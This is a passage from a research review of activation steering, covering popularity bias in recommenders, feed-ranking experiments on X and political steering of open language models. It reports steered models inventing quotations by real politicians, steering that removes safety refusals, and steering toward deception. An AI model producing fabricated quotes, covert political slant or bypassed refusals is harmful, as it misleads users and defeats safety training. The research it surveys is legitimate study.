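Holzleitner and colleagues also tested two re-ranking methods against this trend. One, xQuAD, promotes less popular items, while the other matches the popularity of each user's recommendations to that of the items in their history, as SPREE also aims to do. On MovieLens-1M, both reduced popularity bias for all 50 rounds, as long as re-ranking had a high weight (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). On Epinions, where the average user has rated only about 35 of more than 8,000 items, the methods often had little effect. This resembles PopSteer's difficulties on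 the Steam data and suggests that these corrections are weakest where the system has the least data on obscure items.

The simulation probably overstates the re-rankers' benefits in one respect. Its users pick at random, so an obscure song on the list gets as many plays as a hit. If real listeners skip songs they don't recognise, those songs gain fewer plays, and the next version of the system learns less about them. But real people also find music through friends and radio, which could weaken the feedback loop.

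Even a lasting correction may not help everyone. Holzleitner and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of a system that suggests connections between people, as LinkedIn does. Fairness interventions improved the overall figures, but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run.

None of these simulations steered activations, and steering raises two further problems. First, retraining changes the weights and can move the popularity direction, so an operator would have to find the direction again for each new version. This should be easy, because it requires only invented users and averaging. The second problem is harder to fix and affects SPREE in particular. As recommended items fill users' histories, SPREE increasingly matches its recommendations to its own earlier ones. The PCE could then keep improving while the lists drifted away from what people would have chosen.

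### Evidence from live services

A live test could settle some of these questions, but no published test appears to have given real users recommendations from a recommender with edited activations. The closest is probably an experiment at the broadcaster TV 2. *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised comparison on the live service, using recommendations that matched each user's preference for popular or niche programmes. The method reduced popularity bias while keeping users interested and engaged. This result is encouraging for personal steering because the method had much the same aim as SPREE, although it did not edit activations.

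The best evidence on attitudes comes from social media. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the order of posts on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign to test the effect on affective polarization, or hostility towards supporters of the other party. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model, which scored political posts on eight factors, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post that showed at least four factors counted as hostile.

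The experiment lasted ten days, three of normal use and then seven with changed feeds, and 1,256 people completed it. In one arm, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts at random positions, which raised exposure by 23%. Each arm had its own control group, whose feed order was unchanged.

Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to rate their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Less exposure raised the rating by 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and more exposure lowered it by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of change in American polarization. The intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. But the two effects went in opposite directions, as the theory predicts,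 which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Most participants (74%) noticed no change in their experience of X. Those who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but this effect was no longer detectable after the experiment. The survey about the other party came only a day after the feeds returned to normal, so the greater warmth toward that party may also have faded later.

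Opinions about specific issues may be easier to shift than feelings towards a party. In the 2023 experiment on X's feed by Gauthier and colleagues, which 4,965 people completed, switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
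- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively

It had no measurable effect on party identification or affective polarization.

In the same experiment, people on the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds, which contain only posts from accounts they follow, would then have included 9 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who never switched. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may be why turning the algorithm off did not reverse its effects, since people kept seeing posts from accounts they had found through it. They caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. If their explanation is right, removing a steering vector could restore a recommender's old behaviour but leave its users'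 feeds changed.

Piccardi and colleagues rearranged posts after X had ranked them, and Gauthier and colleagues moved people between two feeds that X already offered, so neither experiment edited a model's activations. Users respond to the feed they see, so steering that produced the same feed should have the same effect. But the published tests of steering mostly concern films, music, beer and restaurants, and none shows that an edit could remove 91% of hostile posts while leaving the rest of a feed intact.

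Outsiders would find it hard to run the missing experiment. Browser extensions can now support large studies. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used one to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, with 9,386 participants. But an extension receives a feed that the platform has already ranked, and it has no access to the activations on the platform's servers. Researchers could apply their own steered model to the posts that the extension collects, but they could choose only from posts the platform had sent. Piccardi and colleagues ran into this limit when they wanted to add hostile posts, and had to take them from other participants' feeds.

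Researchers can avoid that limit by building a separate test platform, but the variety of real content is hard to recreate on one. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports this difficulty and also finds that real platforms increasingly restrict collaboration and access to data. A full test of steering on a large service would therefore need the operator's cooperation.

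## Can steering change the political content of an assistant's answers?

Steering can change the political content of an assistant's answers, at least in small models. Researchers can study this without a platform's cooperation by downloading models such as Meta's Llama and editing their activations. They have made models argue for either side of an issue, adopt one party's vocabulary, and discuss or avoid sensitive topics. But the same edit can change one answer a lot and push another the wrong way, and removing a partisan direction from the activations doesn't reliably make answers neutral.

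### Finding a political direction

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for representations of political ideology in three open models with about seven billion weights each. They examined the models' attention heads, which bring information from earlier words into the processing of the current one. One of the models, Llama-2-7b-chat, has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

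Kim and colleagues gave each model 552 prompts, one for each lawmaker in the US Congress of 2019 to 2021 and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by that politician. For every head, they trained a probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score from the head's activation. Political scientists calculate this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

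The probe on the best head in each model ranked politicians outside its training data in nearly the right order, with a correlation of about 0.85 between predicted and actual ranks. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation was about 0.15.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the models had just memorised the scores, which probably appear in their training data. They applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant, so the heads seem to track something more general than voting records.

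*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) started from how politicians write instead of how they vote, using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. Tam ran the tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a probe at each layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones.

At layer 18, the probe reached an AUC of 0.945. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. If two Republican tweets score 3 and 1, and two Democratic tweets score 2 and 0, the Republican tweet scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1, when every Republican tweet scores higher than every Democratic one.

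A simple difference of averages gave a much worse classifier, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. A simpler possible explanation is that activations vary with topic, length and tone as well as party, and a trained probe can learn to discount that variation, while a difference of averages does not correct for it.

The direction that best identifies a party isn't necessarily the best one for steering. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used differences of averages to steer an 8B Llama 3.1 model, and the model's political answers still moved both left and right.

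### How far the answers move

Kim and colleagues steered the model by adding each probe's weights to the activation of its head for every word the model wrote. They varied the steering strength from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative) and the number of heads they steered from 16 to 96. The resulting 1,134 short essays covered nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. On a sample of the essays, its ratings closely matched those of ten human annotators with a balanced mix of party loyalties.

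Essays became more conservative as steering strength increased. The correlation between strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama-2 but only about 0.4 for the other two models, Mistral and Vicuna. A correlation of 0.4 means that steering strength accounts for about 16% of the variation in slant. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold a wider range of positions on the first two. The text became incoherent at strengths beyond 30 in either direction.

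Gurgurov and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They steered a quarter of the model's heads and presented every statement with 11 different wordings of the instructions. In English, the results moved towards the intended side with every wording.

Directions found in English also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but sometimes made many answers unusable. At the main strength tested, steering left raised the number of unusable Turkish answers from fewer than one to about 33 of 62, and steering right raised the number of unusable Romanian answers from three to about 26. Nearly all the English answers remained usable. Some of the apparent political shift in Turkish and Romanian might therefore come from a change in which statements the model answered. *Bias Beyond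 Borders* (2026) tries to make steering more consistent across languages by finding a vector in each language, mapping them all into a shared space, and applying a single direction there.

A single left–right axis may also be too crude. France's National Front, for example, was widely described as far right but supported some left-leaning economic policies. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore found separate directions for the economy, foreign affairs, civil liberties and social values.

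In one example, Mistral-7B was asked whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, its answer described both sides. Steering left produced an answer that cast doubt on whether inherited wealth reflects personal effort. Steering right produced a muddled, partly supportive answer at a strength of 1.5, an enthusiastic endorsement at 2, and a string of repeated phrases at 2.5. The useful range of strengths was narrow, at least for this question.

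Steering can also change a model's activations without changing the stance it expresses. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B whether taxing the rich to help the poor would have a positive or negative effect. They translated the activations at each layer into the words the model was closest to producing. When they steered the model politically to the right, the leading word was "negative" until the last two layers, where it became "subject", which could be the start of a reply that the question is subjective. They also saw something similar in a Llama model, where steering against the leaning of the input strengthened the word "neutral". Training models to avoid taking sides may therefore block some steering, although it didn't block all of it.

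### Reversed stances and invented quotations

Tam tested steering on 150 prompts, mostly on issues where the two American parties disagree. The edits either pushed the layer-18 activation left or right by 15% to 30% of its length or ablated the partisan direction. Tam gives these examples:

| Opening | Steered left | Steered right | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would… | insure every American more fairly | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" | be a step back for patient care |
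| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would… | raise pay for about 41 million workers | cost the average family about $1,200 a year | help low-paid workers but might cost jobs |
| Repealing Obamacare would… | be "reckless" | raise costs for people who are already ill | cause a public health crisis |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be… | a "grave threat" to democracy | a power grab by Trump, though a larger court is constitutional | a disaster for American democracy |
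| Bernie Sanders represents… | the progressive wing of the Democratic Party | "the radical left" | Vermont in the US Senate |

In one of the three patterns Tam describes, steering reverses the answer's stance, as with Medicare for All and the minimum wage. In another, it changes the vocabulary and style more than the content. For example, both steered descriptions of Sanders place him on the left, but one is admiring and the other hostile.

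Tam also counts the Obamacare example as a change of register, because both completions oppose repeal and differ only in whom they cite. It could equally be a failure of steering, since steering the model right didn't produce a conservative position. The Supreme Court example looks backwards, because expanding the court was mainly a Democratic idea, yet the model attacked it when steered left and partly defended it when steered right. Tam calls the effects "systematic and predictable" but doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts showed each pattern, so it's hard to know how typical the successes are.

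The third pattern is that the steered model invents statements by real people. When Tam steered right by only 15%, the completion about Medicare for All quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks predicting a tax increase of 20% to 30%. The leftward completion about the Supreme Court quoted Barack Obama at a party fundraiser. Tam could not trace either quotation to a real statement. Across the 150 prompts, the model usually quoted people whose real politics matched the steered direction. Invented quotations could mislead readers more than a biased adjective, because readers who trust the named person have a reason to believe the claim.

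But it isn't clear that steering made the model invent things more often. Ablation also produced an invented opinion article, with a false byline and a precise date. Tam's examples compare steered answers with ablated ones, not with the unedited model's, and small language models often make up sources when asked to continue a sentence. Steering may mainly have changed whose name the model used.

Steering also changed the answers to some questions that did not mention politics. When asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, but Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right, where it also stressed low costs. When asked about the American Dream, it brought up a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates on the mistreatment of Black Americans when steered left and a conservative podcast when steered right. Its advice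 about cars and home energy showed no clear partisan change. These are only five prompts, but they suggest that a check for political slant should include everyday questions as well as policy debates.

### Why removing the direction doesn't make answers neutral

Ablating a partisan direction can make an assistant's answers more neutral, but it does not always do so. For the Sanders prompt, it produced a plain biographical fact, and the minimum wage answer mentioned both benefits and costs. The other three answers in the table still took a side.

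Tam offers three possible explanations, which could all be true together:

- The model may lean left in general, because of its training text or the people who rated its answers. If that lean is spread throughout the weights, removing one direction won't remove it.
- Partisanship may occupy several directions, of which the probe found only the strongest.
- Later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from information that the edit left in place.

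The first explanation can't account for all the results, because after ablation the model called Medicare for All a step back for patient care and court-packing a disaster, views more typical of conservatives. The other two fit leftover slant toward either side. They also fit the experiment by Lu and colleagues in which ablating a gender direction made activations more alike but recommendations less alike.

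A fourth possible reason is that zero isn't necessarily the midpoint between the parties. Suppose Democratic text averages 1 along the direction and Republican text averages 5. The midpoint is 3, but ablation sets every activation's value along it to 0, which is further left than the average Democratic text. An engineer could set the value to 3 instead, but that would make answers neutral only if the midpoint between the two parties' tweets were a good definition of neutrality.

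Removing partisan information from a model doesn't necessarily make its answers fair. Completing a sentence such as "Medicare for All would…" tends to involve a judgement, and a model without partisan information still has to write something. A fair answer might set out the best arguments on each side, which requires information about who argues what. Ablation could make this harder by removing the information that distinguishes the sides.

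Adding a vector that pushes against a model's existing political lean also requires someone to decide how hard to push, and therefore which answer counts as unbiased. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) builds such vectors for two 7B models from the weights of probes trained on left- and right-leaning prompts.

Steering can also make a model worse at writing neutrally. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) used Kim and colleagues' method to steer Llama-2 while it rewrote 240 political statements in neutral language. The unsteered model did best. When steered left, the model added a reference to "systemic oppression and discrimination" to its rewrite of a statement about transgender students. Steering right made the rewrites more conservative and sometimes incoherent. A user who asked a steered model for a neutral summary could therefore receive a slanted one presented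 as neutral.

Zhang also asked three models to label the same kind of statements as liberal or conservative. When steered left, Llama-2 labelled most of them conservative, as though the steered position had become the centre. When steered right, it labelled most of them liberal. Llama 3.1 usually did the opposite, and changing the number of steered heads could reverse the effect within a single model. An operator who reused one model's steering settings on another could therefore push answers in the wrong direction.

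### Policy answers and party choices

The experiments so far mostly concern how a model discusses issues. People also use questionnaires such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat to decide how to vote. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on policy statements, and the tool ranks the parties by how closely their positions match theirs. According to *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), people accessed it more than 21 million times for the 2021 federal election.

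In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) steered models along directions for emotions rather than for party, and had them answer the Wahl-O-Mat. Anthropic (2026) had found internal representations of emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shown that they influence what it writes.

Steering Mistral-7B toward positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and steering it toward negative emotions moved them to the right. But its ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. Two other models hardly varied their answers. Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer on 89% of the statements, and Gemma-2-9B did so on 95%.

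Steering can change a model's answers without changing how parties rank by agreement with the model. Suppose a model agrees with party A on 25 of 38 statements and with party B on 18. If steering moves three answers from A's position to B's, the scores become 22 and 21. Party A still comes first, but someone who asked the model about one of those three policies would get a different answer. Hollbeck and colleagues recommend that audits test policy positions separately from party identity.

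Their result doesn't contradict Tam's, because an emotion direction isn't a partisan one and may affect political answers only indirectly. But it does raise a concern for operators with no political aims, because a company that steered its assistant to sound more cheerful might also shift its answers on tax or immigration. The company would miss this side effect if it checked only which party the model favoured. Hollbeck and colleagues also steered Mistral-7B along a direction that separates rule-based moral reasoning from reasoning about consequences. This changed its answers to moral dilemmas but had no such effect on the political tests.

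Zhang tested steering on 40 prompts that each asked how a liberal or a conservative would vote in a contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. With the liberal persona, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden, whichever way Zhang steered them. With the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction and Qwen barely moved, but Llama-2 chose Biden more often when steered right.

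Zhang suggests that models represent voting separately from political language. That may be true, but the personas in the prompts almost determined the answer. Most American liberals would choose Biden over Trump, and a model can predict this whatever its own slant. Asking the model for its own advice, without a persona, would be a fairer test of whether steering can change which candidate an assistant favours.

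### Steering whether a model discusses politics

An operator can also influence political discussion by making an assistant refuse to take part. *Refusal Steering* (2025) studies open Chinese models, which often decline to answer politically sensitive questions. It cites earlier work that found one of them, DeepSeek, suppressed references to government accountability and civic mobilisation while amplifying language aligned with the state.

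The researchers used steering vectors to remove nearly all of these refusals, while the models still refused harmful requests. They could also suppress all political discussion. They needed small edits at several layers because a single large edit didn't give enough control.

*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) uses a related method. It scores how strongly a model refuses each prompt, then finds a vector by contrasting refused prompts with answered ones. A good vector should also track how strong each refusal is, so that researchers can adjust censorship by degrees. The method also covers answers that leave information out, and the researchers extend it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

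Someone who downloads a model that avoids discussing a massacre or a protest movement could use this kind of steering to make it discuss the subject, without paying to retrain it. But steering can recover only what the model learned. If the training data contained mostly the official account, the model might stop refusing and repeat that account.

A government or company could use the same method to make a model withhold information it used to give. Readers have less to check when information is missing than when it is biased. They can compare a biased claim about a protest with other sources, but they may not notice that an answer about a city's history leaves the protest out.

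### From steered text to readers

Nearly all the experiments on slant used models with one to nine billion weights, far smaller than the leading assistants. Tam points out that larger models may spread partisanship over more layers or resist steering in ways that an 8B model does not. Gurgurov and colleagues found that even without steering, larger models from the same family gave more consistently left-leaning and libertarian answers. Results from a 7B model are therefore weak evidence of how easily a leading assistant's operator could steer it, though the operator would also have more data and engineers than these researchers did.

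The measurements also differ from ordinary use. The Political Compass Test and the Wahl-O-Mat make a model choose from fixed options, whereas people usually ask open questions and can argue with the reply. The researchers mostly used other language models to judge longer text. Kim and colleagues checked their judge against human judgments, but Zhang used GPT-5 without human labels, arguing that this was enough to compare the steered versions with each other.

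Hu and colleagues call steering "an undetectable intervention that can subtly shape users' political views", but they did not test whether users could detect it or whether it changed anyone's views. Kim and colleagues recruited ten annotators, who appear to be the only people in any of these experiments to have read steered political text. The annotators rated the slant of the essays, not their own opinions.

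## How reliable is steering compared with prompts and retraining?

An operator who steers an assistant used by millions needs steering to shift answers the intended way on most inputs without changing the model's other behaviour. In published tests, mostly on small models, steering usually shifts the average answer as intended, but it shifts many individual answers the opposite way and has side effects that are hard to predict. A good prompt often works as well and does less damage to the model's other behaviour.

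How much the backfiring matters depends on what the operator wants. Suppose an edit meant to make medical answers more cautious raises a caution score by 3 points on two-thirds of questions and lowers it by 1 point on the rest. The average rises by about 1.7 points, which would satisfy an operator who cares only about the average. But if the assistant answers ten million medical questions a day, the edit would make over three million of those answers less cautious.

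### How often steering backfires

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counted such reversals in Llama 2-7B-Chat. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each set, they calculated a difference-of-averages vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. A language model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. The test compares

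m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

with and without steering. Steering raised m on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst, where the edit was as likely to push an answer the wrong way as the right way.

A lower m doesn't always change the answer. If m falls from 4 to 3, the model still prefers the same option. Braun and colleagues also didn't test how often an instruction in the prompt lowered m, so we can't tell from their figure whether prompts backfire less often than steering.

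Two properties of the training examples predicted how well steering would work for a behaviour. One is how closely the differences between paired examples point in the same direction. The steering vector is the average of these differences. If two differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and both point in nearly the same direction as the average (cosine similarity 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and neither difference points in a similar direction (0.32). Steering worked better for behaviours whose differences were closely aligned, as in the first case.

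The other property is how well the two kinds of example separate along the steering vector. The measure of separation, like Cohen's d, depends on the gap between the two averages and the spread within each group. An operator can check both properties before any user sees a steered answer.

Braun concludes in the thesis behind this paper that many behaviours are too complex for a single direction to capture. That would explain the pattern, but the evidence is a correlation across 36 datasets in one model.

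Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this result. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. The two findings may be compatible. Bas and Novak didn't divide the distance by the spread of the examples, and two groups with distant averages can still overlap heavily. They also measured how strongly the steered answers showed a trait, not how much steering had increased it, so a trait the model already had could score well.

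### Which behaviours respond

Bas and Novak built each vector from five prompts that encouraged a behaviour and five that discouraged it or were neutral, and they combined each prompt with 20 questions. For comparison, they gave the same model a simple prompt that told it who to be. GPT-4.1 scored how well the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
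|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that steering can change a model's manner but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. If so, steering is best suited to traits such as agreeableness or flattery, which could affect how users feel about an assistant whatever they ask it.

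Even successful steering made answers less relevant and coherent. Relevance to the question averaged 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence averaged 49, compared with about 88. These averages may include steering strengths that would not be sensible to use in practice. As strength increased, trait scores rose and then fell, while relevance and coherence declined throughout.

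Damage of this kind could mislead people when a model summarises a document for them. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They made each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity. Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability well, but it produced toxic text only at strengths above about 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it.

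Quality dropped in all the models at steering strengths above 2. Their output first included made-up facts that fitted the steering, then repeated words associated with it. Steering for sentiment produced more made-up facts than steering for readability. A news service that steered its summaries to sound optimistic could therefore report good news that wasn't in the article.

### How far an operator can steer

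In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how strongly a model can be steered before it gets worse at other tasks. Raj steered four models, each with seven or eight billion weights, towards and away from seven behaviours, for 56 cases in total. In each case, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss of accuracy on three tests of knowledge and common sense within a set limit. Raj then repeated the checks on new questions at that strength.

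| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Under the strictest limit, steering changed the behaviour in 23 of the 24 cases, so most failures came from lost accuracy. Raj notes that some of these failures may be due to sampling error, because a one-point loss is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions. Across the selected settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

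Settings that passed three tests could still weaken other skills. At the settings chosen for the three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average. However, Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of the 56 cases.

Steering that worked on multiple-choice questions also didn't always work in ordinary writing. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered the score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. But the score for hallucination, or making things up, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. An operator who relied on the multiple-choice results could make an assistant slightly less truthful while trying to make it more truthful.

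### When concepts overlap

Steering can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to its target, which researchers call entanglement. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of this on a company's own commercial model, tested 29 sparse autoencoder units related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its accuracy on a general knowledge test, whichever unit was steered. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply.

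Within the range, some units had surprising effects. Raising a unit for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A unit for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while a unit specifically about immigration changed it by only 4 points. Anthropic points out that people can't necessarily predict what turning up a unit will do from the text that activates it.

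More encouragingly, steering two units, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced all nine kinds of social bias that the researchers measured. But Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that steering with sparse autoencoders helped only marginally against racial bias in realistic clinical tasks.

The simplest explanation for entanglement is geometric. Suppose v and w are directions for two concepts, both scaled to length one. Adding αv to an activation h changes how far it extends along w:

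(h + αv)·w = h·w + α(v·w)

Steering along one direction also moves the activation along any other direction that isn't at right angles to it. For example, if v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then v·w is 0.6, so steering along v with a strength of 5 also moves the activation 3 units along w.

Overlap is a poor guide to side effects, however. Across 1,176 measurements, Raj compared the overlap between pairs of behaviour vectors with how steering one behaviour changed the other. Overlap weakly predicted whether the second behaviour would increase or decrease (a correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted the size of the change (0.04). Overlap doesn't account for how later layers transform the edited activation. Operators therefore have to test for side effects rather than infer them from overlap.

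In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models, with two to eight billion weights, to make them show less bias, hallucinate less or stop refusing harmful requests. They then used 18 datasets to check for changes in nine areas. Reasoning barely changed, but social behaviours such as sycophancy worsened most, by up to 76%.

Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political answers, with effects ranging from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. Llama moved right and Gemma moved left. An operator could therefore change an assistant's political slant by accident, as with the emotion directions that Hollbeck and colleagues tested. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, which would force many directions to overlap.

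They also tested two safeguards. The first rejects any setting that changes the model's answers to ordinary prompts too much. Without it, side effects often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. The second, conditional steering, applies the edit only if a prompt's activations resemble those of the targeted kind of prompt. This usually reduced side effects, but it worked poorly for bias because ordinary prompts triggered the edit too often.

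Steering can have side effects on how a model argues. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared steered and unsteered answers from three models on 11 behaviours. Another language model scored each answer on 15 qualities, such as formality and use of evidence. Scores showed a statistically significant change in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and quality. Ambiguity increased in 94% of the tests for that quality and contradiction in 91%. Support for claims fell in 49% and rose in 33%. Standard fluency measures largely missed these changes.

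An edit unrelated to clarity could therefore give users vaguer and less consistent answers. Adarsh and colleagues tried to correct such changes by adding a second vector for the affected quality. This restored the original score in 78% of cases, and the model kept the intended behaviour in about 93%. The correction worked more often when it removed an unwanted quality than when it restored a lost one.

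The 78% figure is probably higher than an operator would achieve. Adarsh and colleagues tried the correction only on answers they already knew had changed drastically, and counted a success if any of several strengths worked. An operator would have to find the affected answers and choose a strength in advance. The researchers also read 484 of the successful corrections and found a defect, such as repetition, in about a quarter of them.

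### Prompts and retraining on the same tasks

With recommenders, steering often did better than re-ranking. An assistant's operator has a stronger alternative, which is to tell the model what to do.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion weights. The task was to make a model's answers express one of 500 concepts. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a short instruction for each concept. The table shows some of their results for the smaller model. The first three columns of figures are changes on scales from 0 to 2. The last column is the share of a method's overall improvement in English that remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

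| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA (retraining a small set of added weights) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Steering that imitates a prompt | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Steering by difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

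The best steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt, but reduced relevance by over four times as much. Steering by subtracting averages had only a third of the prompt's effect and did more damage. Yang and colleagues also combined 11 measures of side effects, including mathematics, bias and safety. On both models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also had worse side effects.

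The combined score gives all 11 measures equal weight, which may not match an operator's priorities. Any method will lose some relevance on this task, because an answer about tax that has to mention boats is less relevant than one that doesn't. The fine-tuning figures are less certain than the others because they cover only 13 concepts instead of 50.

Better steering methods are narrowing the gap. In earlier tests on the AxBench benchmark, sparse autoencoders steered worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled the autoencoders' units more carefully and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. The prompt-imitating method in the table, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), learns how a prompt changes activations and reproduces that effect with a vector whose strength varies from word to word.

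Steering also compares best with prompting when the target is broad. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering sometimes matched or beat prompting on the most general targets for personality, sentiment and language, but fell well behind on specific ones. So an operator might use steering to make an assistant generally positive, but a written instruction would work better for controlling when and how the assistant expresses that positivity.

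How steering compares with prompts also depends on the size of the model. In summarisation tests by Braun and colleagues, steering gave stronger control than prompts on small models. On a sentiment scale where zero is neutral, a prompt for optimism raised the average score of summaries by a Llama model with one billion weights from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering at a strength of 2 raised it to 0.79. On larger models, the two methods had similar effects, and prompts did almost no harm to quality.

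Combining steering with prompting gave the best results. With an encouraging prompt, a Gemma model with 12 billion weights reached a sentiment score of about 0.5 at a steering strength of only 0.5. Without the prompt, it needed a strength of about 1.5, which is much closer to the level where quality starts to decline.

### What steering still offers

Steering's clearest advantages over prompts are that an operator can adjust its strength in small steps and that users can't easily override it. Kirk and colleagues chose it for these two reasons. Changing a multiplier is easy, whereas it is hard to write a prompt that makes an assistant exactly 10% warmer. But equal steps in strength don't produce equal changes in behaviour, and too much steering can reduce the intended effect.

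A runtime edit is also easy to reverse. Prompts are too, so this is an advantage only over retraining. Some retraining is also reversible, since an operator can remove the weights that LoRA adds.

Steering also takes fewer resources than retraining. Computing a difference-of-averages vector requires only a few hundred examples and no training. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the vector takes up about 16 kilobytes. A prompt can take even less work to create, but the model has to process it in every conversation.

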